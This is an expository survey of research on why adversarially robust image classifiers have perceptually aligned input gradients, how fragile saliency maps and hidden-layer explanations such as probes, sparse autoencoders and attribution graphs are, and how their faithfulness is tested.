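For a standard network trained on photographs, the input gradient usually looks like noise. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that the gradients of adversarially trained networks are "significantly more human-aligned", meaning that features of the pictured object are visible in the map. They reason that people don't notice the tiny changes that adversarial training defends against, so a network that has learned to ignore those changes should be closer to human vision.

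Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, use the term slightly differently, to describe what happens when someone repeatedly changes an image in the direction that raises the score of a chosen class. The image starts to look like that class if the network was adversarially trained, but only gets grainier if the network is a standard one.

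Kaur and colleagues tested whether this also happens with randomised smoothing, another way to build a robust classifier. It averages a network's output over many noisy copies of the input, and a theorem guarantees that the label stays the same under any sufficiently small change. They used a ResNet-50 trained on noisy ImageNet pictures and smoothed it with noise of standard deviation 0.5, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. They let the image change by a Euclidean distance of up to 40, or about 0.10 per pixel value if spread evenly. Features of the target class appeared, as they did with the adversarially trained network. The pictures often lacked overall coherence, and one "solar dish" consisted of several overlapping dishes. More smoothing noise tended to produce a single object, while less noise scattered parts of the object around the image.

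They followed the average logit gradient over 20 noisy copies of the input, which is the SmoothGrad formula. The resemblance to the object can therefore come from averaging over noise, which could be considered part of either the model or the attribution method.

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a survey, notes that claims about robust models' alignment with human vision rest mostly on visualisations and still need a formal test. The pattern persists in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), which found that more robust networks generally had more recognisable structure in the gradients that an attacker uses to reconstruct training data. Researchers have proposed four main explanations for the resemblance, and each gives a different account of what the map contains.

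### Distance to the decision boundary

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, start from a linear classifier that predicts one of two classes from the sign of $f(x)=w^\top x$. Let $\rho(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest input with a different label, and let the alignment $\alpha(x)$ measure how well the image matches its own gradient. For this classifier the two are equal:

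$$\rho(x)=\frac{|w^\top x|}{\|w\|}=\frac{|x^\top\nabla f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}=\alpha(x)$$

With weights $(0,1)$, the two-pixel image $(3,4)$ is at distance 4 from the boundary. With weights $(0.6,\,0.8)$, which point in the same direction as the image, the distance is 5. No weights can give a larger distance, because the image has length 5.

The gradient of a linear model is the same for every image, though, so the saliency map doesn't adapt to the image. Some images are far from the boundary because they happen to look like the weights. The equality between alignment and distance also depends on how the pixels are encoded. If the encoding subtracts 1 from each pixel, the image becomes $(2,3)$ and the model needs a bias of 1.4 to give the same scores. The distance is still 5, but the alignment falls to 3.6.

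For deep networks, Etmann and colleagues estimate the distance by treating the network as linear around $x$. Write $g$ for the gradient of the difference between the predicted class's logit and that of its nearest rival, $\alpha_g$ for the image's alignment with $g$, and $\beta$ for the part of that difference that comes from the network's bias terms. Then the estimated distance $\tilde\rho$ satisfies

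$$\tilde\rho(x)\le\alpha_g(x)+\frac{|\beta|}{\|g\|}$$

In a ReLU network without biases, the last term is zero and the identity holds again. Otherwise, this is only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, so an image can have high alignment and still be close to the boundary. Mapping the gradient of only the predicted logit adds another error, because that gradient can point in a different direction from $g$.

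They tested this on networks trained with a penalty on the size of the loss gradient, which makes networks more robust. On ImageNet, median alignment rose steadily with median robustness. On handwritten digits, it rose and then levelled off. For individual images, alignment and robustness were highly correlated on the digits but showed no visible relation on ImageNet. So despite the average trend, a clear map for one ImageNet image doesn't show that its prediction is hard to change. As robustness increased on ImageNet, the alignment term's share of the bound grew from below 0.55 to almost 0.85, which suggests that the networks became more linear.

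Etmann and colleagues warn against equating alignment with interpretability. On a digit with a black background, the background pixels are zero, so they add nothing to the numerator of the alignment score, even if the map correctly marks a place where a missing stroke matters. Alignment doesn't measure stability either. For the $\max(x_1,x_2)$ model, it is 1.00 at both A and B, although the two gradient maps are opposites.

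### A model of the images inside the classifier

Srinivas and Fleuret explain the resemblance by reading a classifier's logits as a description of what each class looks like. If all classes are equally common, one can define a probability density over images for each class $i$ by

$$p(x\mid y=i)\propto e^{f_i(x)},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad\nabla f_i(x)=\nabla\log p(x\mid y=i)$$

The logit gradient then points in the direction that makes the image more typical of class $i$. If this implicit density is close to the real distribution of images, the gradient should look like the object.

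Classification doesn't require the two to be close. Suppose the input is a single number that clusters around 2 for class 1 and around 0 for class 2, with a standard deviation of 1. The logits $f_1=-\tfrac12(x-2)^2$ and $f_2=-\tfrac12x^2$ describe both clusters correctly, and the gradient of $f_1$ is $2-x$, which always points to the centre of class 1. Adding $\tfrac12x^2$ to both logits, which is the softmax shift again, gives $f_1=2x-2$ and $f_2=0$. The probabilities are exactly the same, but the gradient of $f_1$ is 2 everywhere, so following it leads past the class and never stops. A network can therefore classify perfectly without being able to produce a typical example, and any ability to produce one isn't part of how it classifies.

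Srinivas and Fleuret tested the idea by training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One was trained with an extra term that pulls its implicit density towards the data (score matching), another with a term that pushes it away, and a third with a penalty on gradient size. They generated images by following each network's gradients and checked how often a separately trained classifier recognised the intended class.

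| Training | Accuracy on test photographs | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Density pushed away from the data | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Penalty on gradient size | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| Density pulled towards the data | 72.2% | 72.8% |

The networks with the two highest recognition rates also had the clearest gradient maps. The best result came from the gradient penalty, which has no density term, and Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why it works. They conjecture that adversarial training has a similar effect because it acts roughly like a gradient penalty. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) derives a related gradient-alignment objective that is implicit in training for randomised smoothing. Kaur and colleagues got more convincing pictures by raising the average logit than by lowering the smoothed network's loss. The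 density account would predict this, because the loss doesn't depend on the implicit density.

On this account, the resemblance is a reason for caution. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that logit gradients capture the implicit density rather than the classification people want to understand, and they advise against using logit gradients for interpretation at all.

### Gradients that stay on the data manifold

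Most combinations of pixel values don't look like a photograph of anything. A common assumption is that real images lie on a manifold, a thin curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. At an image $x$, a small perturbation along the surface gives another plausible image, while a perturbation at right angles to it gives something like static. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, use this to explain the resemblance. With $u$ for random noise, $u_{\text{off}}$ for its part at right angles to the surface, and $P_x$ for the projection onto the surface's directions at $x$, they define two ratios:

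$$\rho_1=\frac{\mathbb E\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb E\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]},\qquad \rho_2=\frac{\|\nabla f(x)-P_x\nabla f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}$$

The first ratio is small if the model is off-manifold robust, meaning that noise off the surface changes its output much less than noise in general does. The second ratio is small if the gradient lies almost along the surface. They prove in their first theorem that the two ratios become equal as the noise shrinks to zero. For example, if the surface is the horizontal axis and the gradient is $(3,1)$, both ratios are $1^2/(3^2+1^2) = 1/10$ in that limit.

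The theorem is nearly a restatement, because the gradient determines the effect of a tiny change. The argument for why robust training makes the ratio small is more informative. A penalty on gradient size splits into a part along the surface and a part at right angles to it. Reducing the part along the surface makes the classes harder to tell apart, because that is where they differ. Training can shrink the other part first, because doing so doesn't worsen the fit to the training data.

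A gradient along the surface could still highlight the background, because real photographs have real backgrounds. Srinivas and colleagues therefore separate the signal, the part of an image that carries information about its class, from the distractor, which doesn't depend on the class. For the Bayes optimal classifier, the best that anyone could build with full knowledge of the data,

$$\nabla\log p(y=i\mid x)=\nabla\log p(x\mid y=i)-\sum_j p(y=j\mid x)\,\nabla\log p(x\mid y=j)$$

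The distractor contributes the same amount to every class's term, so it cancels, and the gradient lies only on the signal. They hypothesise that gradients look right to people exactly when they lie only on the signal. Some datasets have no distractor. If the background helps identify the class, as it may when there are many varied classes, even the best classifier's gradient should highlight it.

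For the test on CIFAR-10, they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, to estimate a surface of 128 dimensions at each image, out of 3,072. They trained ResNet-18 networks with several methods, including a gradient penalty, randomised smoothing and adversarial training, each at many strengths. To measure the resemblance, they compared each network's gradient with the log-density gradient from a diffusion model (an image generator that learns this quantity directly), using a similarity measure that matches human judgements well. Three regimes appeared as the training for robustness became stronger:

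| Regime | Sensitivity off the surface | Sensitivity along the surface | Accuracy | Gradient resembles the diffusion model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High | Normal | High | Little |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Low | Normal | High | Most |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Low | Falls sharply | Less again |

The pattern was the same across training methods. On ImageNet, gradients resembled the object more as networks became more robust. On a version with smaller images, where the experiments also included excessively robust networks, the resemblance eventually fell along with accuracy. Too much robustness makes the map worse because the network stops responding to differences between real images of different classes.

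The experiment shows that robust networks' logits contain a better model of what images look like, as Srinivas and Fleuret had proposed, but not that their gradients pick out what decides the class. The diffusion model's gradient includes the background, whereas the background cancels in the theorem about the Bayes optimal classifier. The main comparison on CIFAR-10 also summed the logit gradients of all ten classes, and a softmax shift can change that sum arbitrarily, although using one class at a time gave similar results. Better evidence that robust gradients pick out what decides the class comes from a smaller test in which each image contained a digit and a meaningless letter "A", much like BlockMNIST. The standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and this difference was much larger for the robust network.

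A gradient that lies on the data manifold can still be fragile, because it can change direction without leaving the manifold. In the $\max(x_1,x_2)$ model, if realistic inputs fill the whole plane, every gradient lies on the manifold, including the two opposite ones at A and B.

A robust network's gradient at a photograph can resemble the object even though the full set of inputs that the network accepts varies in ways that have little to do with photographs. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) measures how far the main directions of variation in natural images coincide with those in a network's perceptual manifold, roughly the set of inputs that the network confidently assigns to a class. Standard networks scored no better than chance, and the most robust ones only slightly better.

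### Gradients that point at the nearest boundary

*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) argues that a saliency map for a classifier should show what keeps an input on its side of the decision boundary. For a linear classifier, the input gradient does this because it is perpendicular to the boundary, which is what "normal" means in the title. In a ReLU network, the boundary consists of many flat pieces, and the gradient at $x$ may be perpendicular to a plane that isn't part of the actual boundary.

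Let $x'$ be the nearest boundary point and $n$ the perpendicular vector there. If the gradient changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance around $x$, then

$$\|n-\nabla f(x)\|\le\lambda\,\|x-x'\|$$

The condition here requires a stable gradient, which robust predictions don't guarantee. A robust network's decision boundaries are also further away, which makes the right-hand side larger unless $\lambda$ falls by more.

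In their experiments, the distance between the input gradient at an image and the gradient at the nearest boundary point they could find fell from 59.9 for a standard ResNet-50 to 1.23 for a robust one on CIFAR-10, and from 8.48 to 0.41 on ImageNet. These distances aren't adjusted for the lengths of the gradients, which robust training reduces. If both gradients become 20 times shorter, the distance between them does too, even if the angle stays the same, so angles would have been better evidence.

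Their $n$ is also the gradient of the predicted class's logit alone, whereas the perpendicular to the boundary between two classes is the gradient of the difference between the two logits. A softmax shift can therefore change their $n$ without moving the boundary.

Wang and colleagues also propose a new method that anyone can apply without retraining. Boundary-based integrated gradients is ordinary integrated gradients with the nearest adversarial example as the baseline instead of a black image. On 1,500 ImageNet photographs, they measured the share of each map's score that fell inside a box drawn around the object:

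| Attribution method | Standard ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients, usual baseline | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Boundary-based integrated gradients | 0.54 | 0.74 |

Switching from the method in the first row to the one in the last raises the standard network's figure by 0.07, and changing the network raises the input gradient's figure by 0.13. Both the method and the model affect how closely a map follows the object. But the box only shows where the object is, so a map that matches it may not show what the network used. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that boxes are imperfect ground truth. Since the boxes could cover up to 80% of the picture, even a map that spread its score evenly could do well on some images.

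Some networks are designed so that this kind of gradient has a precise meaning. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes networks whose output can never change by more than the input does, trained with a loss from optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. Their gradients point towards the closest real example of a different class. A map of these gradients shows how to change the image into another class, but not necessarily what the prediction relies on.

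### Do aligned gradients make a model robust?

The explanations so far describe how robustness makes gradients resemble the object. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse. They trained classifiers with an objective that directly rewards aligned gradients, and these classifiers were significantly harder to attack than ordinary ones on several datasets and architectures. Better alignment gave more robustness, and adding the objective to adversarial training also improved robustness.

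This shows that forcing the resemblance on a network changes how the network responds to attacks, so the resemblance isn't purely cosmetic, but it may not be the resemblance itself that helps. Etmann and colleagues had suggested a penalty that would increase alignment directly, and noted that part of it also limits how quickly the score can change, which by itself makes a network more robust. Any objective that specifies what the gradient should be may have a similar side effect.

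The result also makes resemblance weaker evidence of what a network uses. If a developer can train a network to have gradients that look like the object, the map's appearance isn't an independent check on the network. Heo and colleagues had already trained networks to produce maps of the researchers' choosing with little change in accuracy.

### The robust model's map explains the robust model

The same attribution method gives clear maps for robust models, which shows that the input gradient doesn't always produce noise. But a robust model is a different network and may use different features, so its map can't show what the standard model's map should have looked like. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the method works and that the standard model caused the noisy maps.

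Tsipras and colleagues' own example makes this concrete. The first feature equals the label ($+1$ or $-1$) 95% of the time. Each of $d$ other features is random noise with a very slight lean towards the label:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y&\text{with probability }0.95\\-y&\text{with probability }0.05\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)$$

With $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, the average of the 10,000 weak features has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches $y$ 99.9% of the time. An attacker who moves every weak feature by 0.06 can change the mean to $-0.03y$, and a classifier that uses this sign is then right 0.1% of the time. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ is right 95% of the time, and no attack that moves each feature by less than 1 can lower its accuracy.

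| | Classifier on the weak features | Classifier on $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.9% | 95% |
| Accuracy under attack | 0.1% | 95% |
| Gradient for $x_1$ | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient for each weak feature | 0.0001 | 0 |

As images, the first map is a faint grey haze and the second is a single bright dot. Each map exactly describes its own classifier, but someone who used the second map to explain the first classifier would pick out the only feature that classifier ignores. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that, in this setting, any classifier with 99% accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack, so no classifier can have both the accuracy in the first column and the robustness in the second.

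If standard networks trained on photographs are like the first classifier, their noisy maps are accurate, and the fault lies in the networks' reliance on patterns that people can't see. Tsipras and colleagues found something similar on MNIST, where a standard linear classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label, while a robust one ignored pixels whose relation to the label fell below a certain threshold.

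An experiment by Srinivas and Fleuret suggests the opposite. They took their standard CIFAR-100 network and replaced the pixels that a map ranked as least important with the image's average value. If the map is good, accuracy should stay high. They chose the pixels using the standard network's gradients, then repeated the test using the gradients of each of the other three networks. Gradients from the gradient-penalty and score-matched networks identified the standard network's unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did.

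So the standard network depended on regions that its own input gradient didn't mark, which means the gradient failed as a guide to what the network relied on. This doesn't show that the other networks' gradients explain the standard network in general. Their maps follow the object more closely, and blanking the background is unlikely to hurt any accurate classifier much, so a map could do well on this test by finding the object, even if it contained no information about the particular network. A hand-drawn outline of the object might do equally well. The test is also too coarse to show whether the network uses the object's shape or invisible patterns in its texture.

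The question matters in practice because people already build explanation tools on robust networks. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) searches for realistic changes that would alter a prediction, and it measures distances between images with adversarially trained networks because their gradients are perceptually aligned. This biases the search towards directions that the robust networks use. If the classifier being explained is a standard one, the resulting change may look natural but omit the patterns that classifier depends on.

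### Are robust models more explainable?

In *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) distinguish two properties that are often both called "interpretable". A map is plausible if it looks convincing to a person and faithful if it marks what matters to the model. They accept that robust models' maps are more plausible and ask whether those maps are also more faithful.

Nielsen and colleagues began with two common tests. Deletion removes the pixels that a map ranks highest and records how fast accuracy falls, while insertion starts from a blank image, puts those pixels back and records how fast accuracy rises. The two tests ranked the methods in nearly opposite orders. For a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, integrated gradients came first of six methods on deletion and last on insertion, and Grad-CAM did the reverse. They report that an earlier comparison of robust and standard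 networks by Nourelahi and colleagues had run into the same contradiction. Nielsen and colleagues blame the blanked pixels, the problem that ROAR's retraining was meant to avoid.

Their replacement, EvalAttAI, removes nothing. It adds a small multiple of the map $a$ to the image, step by step, and records how quickly accuracy falls:

$$x_{s+1}=x_s+0.1\,a$$

The steeper the fall, the more faithful the map is considered. The study applied this test to a standard ResNet-18, a ResNet-18 trained on noisy images, and a Bayesian network, which keeps track of the uncertainty in its weights. The images came from CIFAR-10 and three sets of small medical images. No type of model was consistently more explainable across the six attribution methods and four datasets. Only the input gradient and SmoothGrad consistently beat a map of random noise. Of the three models, the Bayesian network did best with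 the input gradient.

None of these networks had adversarial training, so the study can't show whether a robust model's map is a better guide to what the model relies on. The test also favours the input gradient, as Nielsen and colleagues expected, because taking small steps along a map measures local sensitivity.

Comparing models with this test is harder still. A robust model is supposed to keep its accuracy on perturbed images, so its accuracy may fall slowly even under a perfectly faithful map, making the map look unfaithful. Nielsen and colleagues divide each result by the accuracy under the random map, which introduces the opposite bias. A noise-trained network withstands the random map well, so any fall caused by a real map looks larger by comparison. These effects probably differ in size between networks. The lack of a consistent winner is therefore weak evidence that robust models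 are no more explainable, but it does show that their more plausible maps don't automatically do better on a measure of faithfulness.

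## How far can explanations drawn from inside a model be trusted?

People use saliency maps to support at least three claims: that the score is sensitive to a feature at one exact input, that the prediction relies on that feature, and that the explanation also holds for similar inputs. Fragility can refute one of these claims without refuting another, so whether to trust a fragile map depends on which claim it is used to support.

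### What each claim needs

Fragility doesn't refute a claim about local sensitivity, because the gradient can be exactly right at each input. It does limit how far from the input the claim applies. A finite-difference test measures this limit. Choose a region $R$ of the image, move every pixel in it by a small step $h$ in the direction of its slope, do the same in the opposite direction, and compare the two scores:

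$$\frac{f(x+hs)-f(x-hs)}{2h}\approx\sum_{i\in R}\left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Here $s$ contains the sign of the slope for pixels in $R$ and zero elsewhere. At point A of the $\max(x_1,x_2)$ model, where the gradient for the first feature is 1, the test gives only 0.75 with a step of 0.02, because that step lowers $x_1$ below $x_2$. Repeating the test with larger steps shows at what step size the gradient stops predicting the change in score well. The score should be a difference between two logits, so that adding the same constant to every logit, which leaves the softmax output unchanged, can't affect the result.

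A claim about reliance needs a removal test, and fragility does more damage here. Write $x'$ for the slightly changed image and $x_{\setminus R}$ for the image with region $R$ replaced. Then

$$\text{reliance}_R(x)-\text{reliance}_R(x')=\big[f(x)-f(x')\big]-\big[f(x_{\setminus R})-f(x'_{\setminus R})\big]$$

Suppose the perturbation changes the scores of the intact image and the image without $R$ by at most 0.1 each. Reliance on $R$ can then differ by at most 0.2 between the original and perturbed images. If the bright area has still moved out of $R$, at least one of the maps is a poor guide to reliance. This does not apply to a network whose score changes under the perturbation only when $R$ is missing, because what that network relies on really has changed.

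Removing part of an image also damages it, so the test needs a control. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), blurring the image regions picked out by features of a hidden layer changed the classifier's prediction in 22.0% of cases, while blurring random regions of the same images changed it in 4.5%. Damage alone therefore accounts for about a fifth of the effect, and the rest is evidence that the selected regions matter.

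Fragility directly refutes only the claim that an explanation holds for similar inputs. To check that claim, a researcher can repeat the explanation on many copies of the input with random noise added, keeping those that have the same label, and then repeat it with a second method. If the same region stays brightest in all 50 copies, the true failure rate could still be about 6%, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. Random noise is also a poor test of the worst case, as the 2019 attacks showed. The second method should work differently from the first, because two methods that both multiply by the input can share an error. In the watermark experiment, all five methods highlighted the watermark whether or not the network had learned to use it.

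### The checks on one pathology image

An invented case, based on the biopsy example, shows how the checks can be used together. A classifier labels a tissue image malignant, with the malignant logit 3.0 higher than the benign one. The input gradient highlights region P. Adding invisible noise to the image reduces the difference between the logits only to 2.9, but the input gradient now highlights region Q.

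The finite-difference test comes first because it takes the least work. If the gradient predicts that nudging P will raise the lead by 0.20 and the measured rise is 0.19, the map correctly gives the sensitivity at this image. If the measured rise is 0.02, the step may be large enough to cross nearby kinks in the model's function. If smaller steps don't close the gap, the software is probably computing the gradient of some other quantity, and the map can't be trusted until that is fixed.

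For the removal test, someone replaces P with ordinary tissue from the same slide, then with a blur, then with the average colour, and does the same to 19 random regions of equal size. If P mattered no more than a random region, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of causing the largest fall. The same replacements on Q, on both regions together and on the noisy copy could give any of these results, where a random region lowers the lead by about 0.1:

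| Fall without P (original, copy) | Fall without Q (original, copy) | Fall without both (original, copy) | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4, 2.3 | 0.1, 0.1 | 2.5, 2.4 | The model relies on P in both images, and the copy's map is misleading about reliance |
| 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1 | 2.5, 2.4 | Either region is enough for the label, and each map shows only one of them |
| 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.2 | Neither map shows what the model relies on |
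| 2.4, 0.2 | 0.2, 2.3 | 2.6, 2.5 | The model switches regions, so both maps are right and the model is unstable |

In the last case, the classifier gives both images the same label but bases it on different tissue in each, so the doctor has a reason to distrust it. The result may also depend on what replaces P. If blurring P changes the classifier's output but putting ordinary tissue in its place doesn't, the classifier may be reacting to the blur itself.

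Only the repetitions can support a claim about other images. If P is the brightest region in 48 of 50 noisy copies, and a method that hides random parts of the image also identifies P, the doctor can expect the explanation to hold under that kind of noise. A second slide from the same patient differs in more than noise, so it needs its own test. If P is brightest in only 20 copies, the removal result still stands for the two images tested, but it doesn't justify saying that the classifier relies on P in general.

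None of these results shows that P contains a tumour. The classifier may rely on a pen mark that a pathologist left next to suspicious tissue. In that case, the map correctly shows what the classifier relied on, and the label may also be correct, but a biopsy at P would be useless.

### Explanations from hidden layers

An explanation can also describe the activity inside the network instead of the input. This is common for language models, where a heatmap over the input words explains little about how the model reached its answer. For an input $x$, the activations of one hidden layer are a long list of numbers, written $h(x)$.

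The simplest such explanation is a concept direction. It assumes that the network represents a concept, such as positive sentiment, as a direction $d$ in the space of activations, so that $d^\top h(x)$ measures how strongly the concept is present. Researchers often find $d$ by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that separates examples with the concept from examples without it. For a direction of length one,

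$$|d^\top h(x)-d^\top h(x')|\le\|h(x)-h(x')\|$$

A large change in a linear probe's output always reflects a large change in the model's activations, whereas the gradient of a ReLU network can jump even when the activations barely change. The probe may still be mislabeled, as when one trained to detect "doctor" has learned to detect "male" instead.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds many directions at once without labelled examples. It is a small network trained to rewrite $h$ as a much longer list $z$ in which nearly all entries are zero, and to recover $h$ from that list:

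$$z=\varphi(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ is a feature, and people name it after the texts that activate it. One common choice of $\varphi$ sets an entry to zero unless it exceeds a threshold, and another keeps only the $k$ largest entries. Both can add instability that the model doesn't have. With a threshold of 0.5, a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 in an entry becomes a drop from 0.51 to 0 once $\varphi$ is applied.

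An attribution graph traces a computation from the words of a prompt to the model's output. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) gives a definition. The nodes are the inputs, the active features and the outputs, and the weight of the edge from feature $s$ to node $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is its linear influence on $t$ for this prompt. This has the same form as gradient times input, with hidden features in place of pixels, so there is no obvious reason for it to be steadier. The tracing also runs on a replacement model, in which sparse features stand in for some of the original layers.

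When an SAE code or a graph changes, the cause may be the language model or the attribution formula, as with saliency maps, or it may be the extra network trained to make the model readable.

### Do these explanations survive small changes?

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested sparse autoencoders for three open language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They used another model to make 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym, and compared the sets of most active features. On average, between 66% and 73% of the features stayed in the set. They also tracked five features per text, chosen as the most or least active, and no synonym switched any of these on or off. The strongest features were therefore stable, and the changes presumably occurred among weaker ones, which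 a small change in activation can move into or out of the set.

The texts were short, mostly 5 to 30 word pieces, so swapping in one synonym changes a text much more than invisible noise changes a photograph. Li and colleagues also didn't require the model's output to stay the same, so some of the turnover may reflect a real change in what the model was about to write.

They also found that a small edit designed to mislead can change most SAE readings, while a linear probe on the model's own activations can still identify the text's main topic or tone. The probe's miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, which suggests that the SAE was fragile rather than the model. But the probe tested only one yes-or-no concept for each dataset. An SAE code covers dozens of finer concepts, which may have changed in the model as well.

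*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compared attribution graphs for five differently worded prompts per question, all with the same answer. The graphs shared significantly more features than expected by chance in all four subject areas, and each feature's activation pattern was consistent across wordings (above 0.90). However, two graphs can share more features than expected by chance and still differ in most of them.

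*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) makes a better comparison, using circuits in language models that rate text. A circuit is the parts of a network, and the connections between them, that support one behaviour. In one case, the circuits found before and after rewording the rating instruction overlapped by 74.9% (shared connections divided by all connections in either). For circuits of 200 connections, that means about 171 stayed the same and 29 changed. Two circuits traced from different halves of the same data, with no rewording, overlapped by only 65% to 70%, and random circuits by less than 5%. Rewording therefore changed the circuit no more than resampling the data did. Without that baseline, a reader might have blamed the wording for the changed connections or concluded that the model was unstable.

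There is less evidence on concept directions. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced the computation that feeds a probe on 100 prompts for each concept. The resulting graphs shared a core of features but differed outside it. The core was most consistent for toxicity and sentiment, and less so for reasoning. The study compared different prompts rather than slightly altered versions of one prompt, so it provides evidence about how general an explanation is, but very little about fragility.

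These comparisons suggest that the core of a hidden-layer explanation stays fairly stable under ordinary rewording, while its less central parts vary. None of them repeats the 2019 design, which held the label fixed and searched for the small change that altered the explanation most, so how far the core can move while the output stays fixed is still largely untested.

SAE codes can also be too stable. *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a clinical text in which "3 doses" becomes "8 doses": the code may barely change, although the difference could matter a great deal to the patient. Three common SAE training methods did little to reduce this weakness, because they reward accurate reconstruction and sparse codes, and neither requires the code to respond to changes that matter.

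### Are robust networks easier to read inside?

If adversarial training made a network's internal features cleaner, that would be a reason to use it for the sake of explanations. This hope is based on the theory of superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. If 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.1 adds only 0.01 per feature to the target, but 0.5 in total. An attacker can use this to activate a feature that isn't present in the image.

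Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained SAEs on ResNet18 networks of varying robustness. With the same number of active features allowed, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Nobody can measure superposition directly in such networks, so Gorton and Lewis treat the lower error as a sign that the more robust networks have less of it.

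A robust network may be easier to reconstruct because it represents less. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tested this on a toy network that represents 100 features in 20 dimensions. Thirty features had large values, up to 6, and seventy had small ones, up to 0.2. After adversarial training, the network dropped exactly the seventy weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, while the standard network dropped none at two of them. This result was almost inevitable because the attacker's budget was a tenth of the average input length, or roughly 1 with these numbers, which is five times the largest value a weak feature could take. Elimadi leaves real networks to later work.

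Elimadi's *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares two copies of GPT-2 Small, a real language model, though a small and old one. Both copies were trained on the same billion additional words and word pieces of web text, the standard copy in the ordinary way and the robust copy with attacks on the vectors that represent the words. Both could still pick the right name to complete a sentence about two people more than 99% of the time. On that task, the robust model had 1,196 active SAE features, 26% fewer than the standard model's 1,612.

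The circuit comparison is closer to what a reader of the model needs. Elimadi ranked the model's 32,491 connections by importance and asked how many of the best ones, with all others carrying signals from a prompt with the names swapped, would reproduce a given share of the normal behaviour:

| Share of behaviour reproduced | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
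| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The counts come from a coarse grid, so equal entries don't necessarily mean equal circuits. A nearly complete account requires about half of all connections in the standard model and about 6% in the robust model. The advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared in the other robust versions and with a second collection of text.

A version of integrated gradients produced the ranking, so the method could account for part of the difference. If gradients rank connections badly in the standard model, as they often rank pixels badly in standard image classifiers, its true circuit could be much smaller than 16,000 connections. The robust model also got worse at a task about which years come after a given year, where its score fell from 0.671 to 0.442 (1 is perfect). The experiment measured how compact the explanations are, but not whether they stay the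 same when a prompt changes slightly.

### Must an explanation be stable to count as evidence?

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that looking inside a model could become part of testing it, because two models can behave identically while one relies on sound reasoning and the other on a brittle shortcut. They say this requires claims about a model's internals to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A reproducible method finds the same mechanism in repeated runs and under small perturbations. Without reproducibility, an apparent flaw in the model may just be noise. None of the four families of methods they grade meets all three standards. Linear probes pass on reproducibility, but sparse autoencoders (SAEs) fail. In one of their examples, a "refusal" feature that an SAE found in chat conversations didn't carry over when the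 same model read web text.

Their main example is a translation model that turns "the doctor" into the masculine "el doctor" in Spanish. A neuron may be active every time this happens. If every doctor in the training data is male and every man is a doctor, the neuron could represent either doctors or men, and the model infers gender from profession only if it represents doctors. Finding out which requires inputs that separate the two, such as a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor, so an explanation of the model's output for a single sentence can't show that the model is biased.

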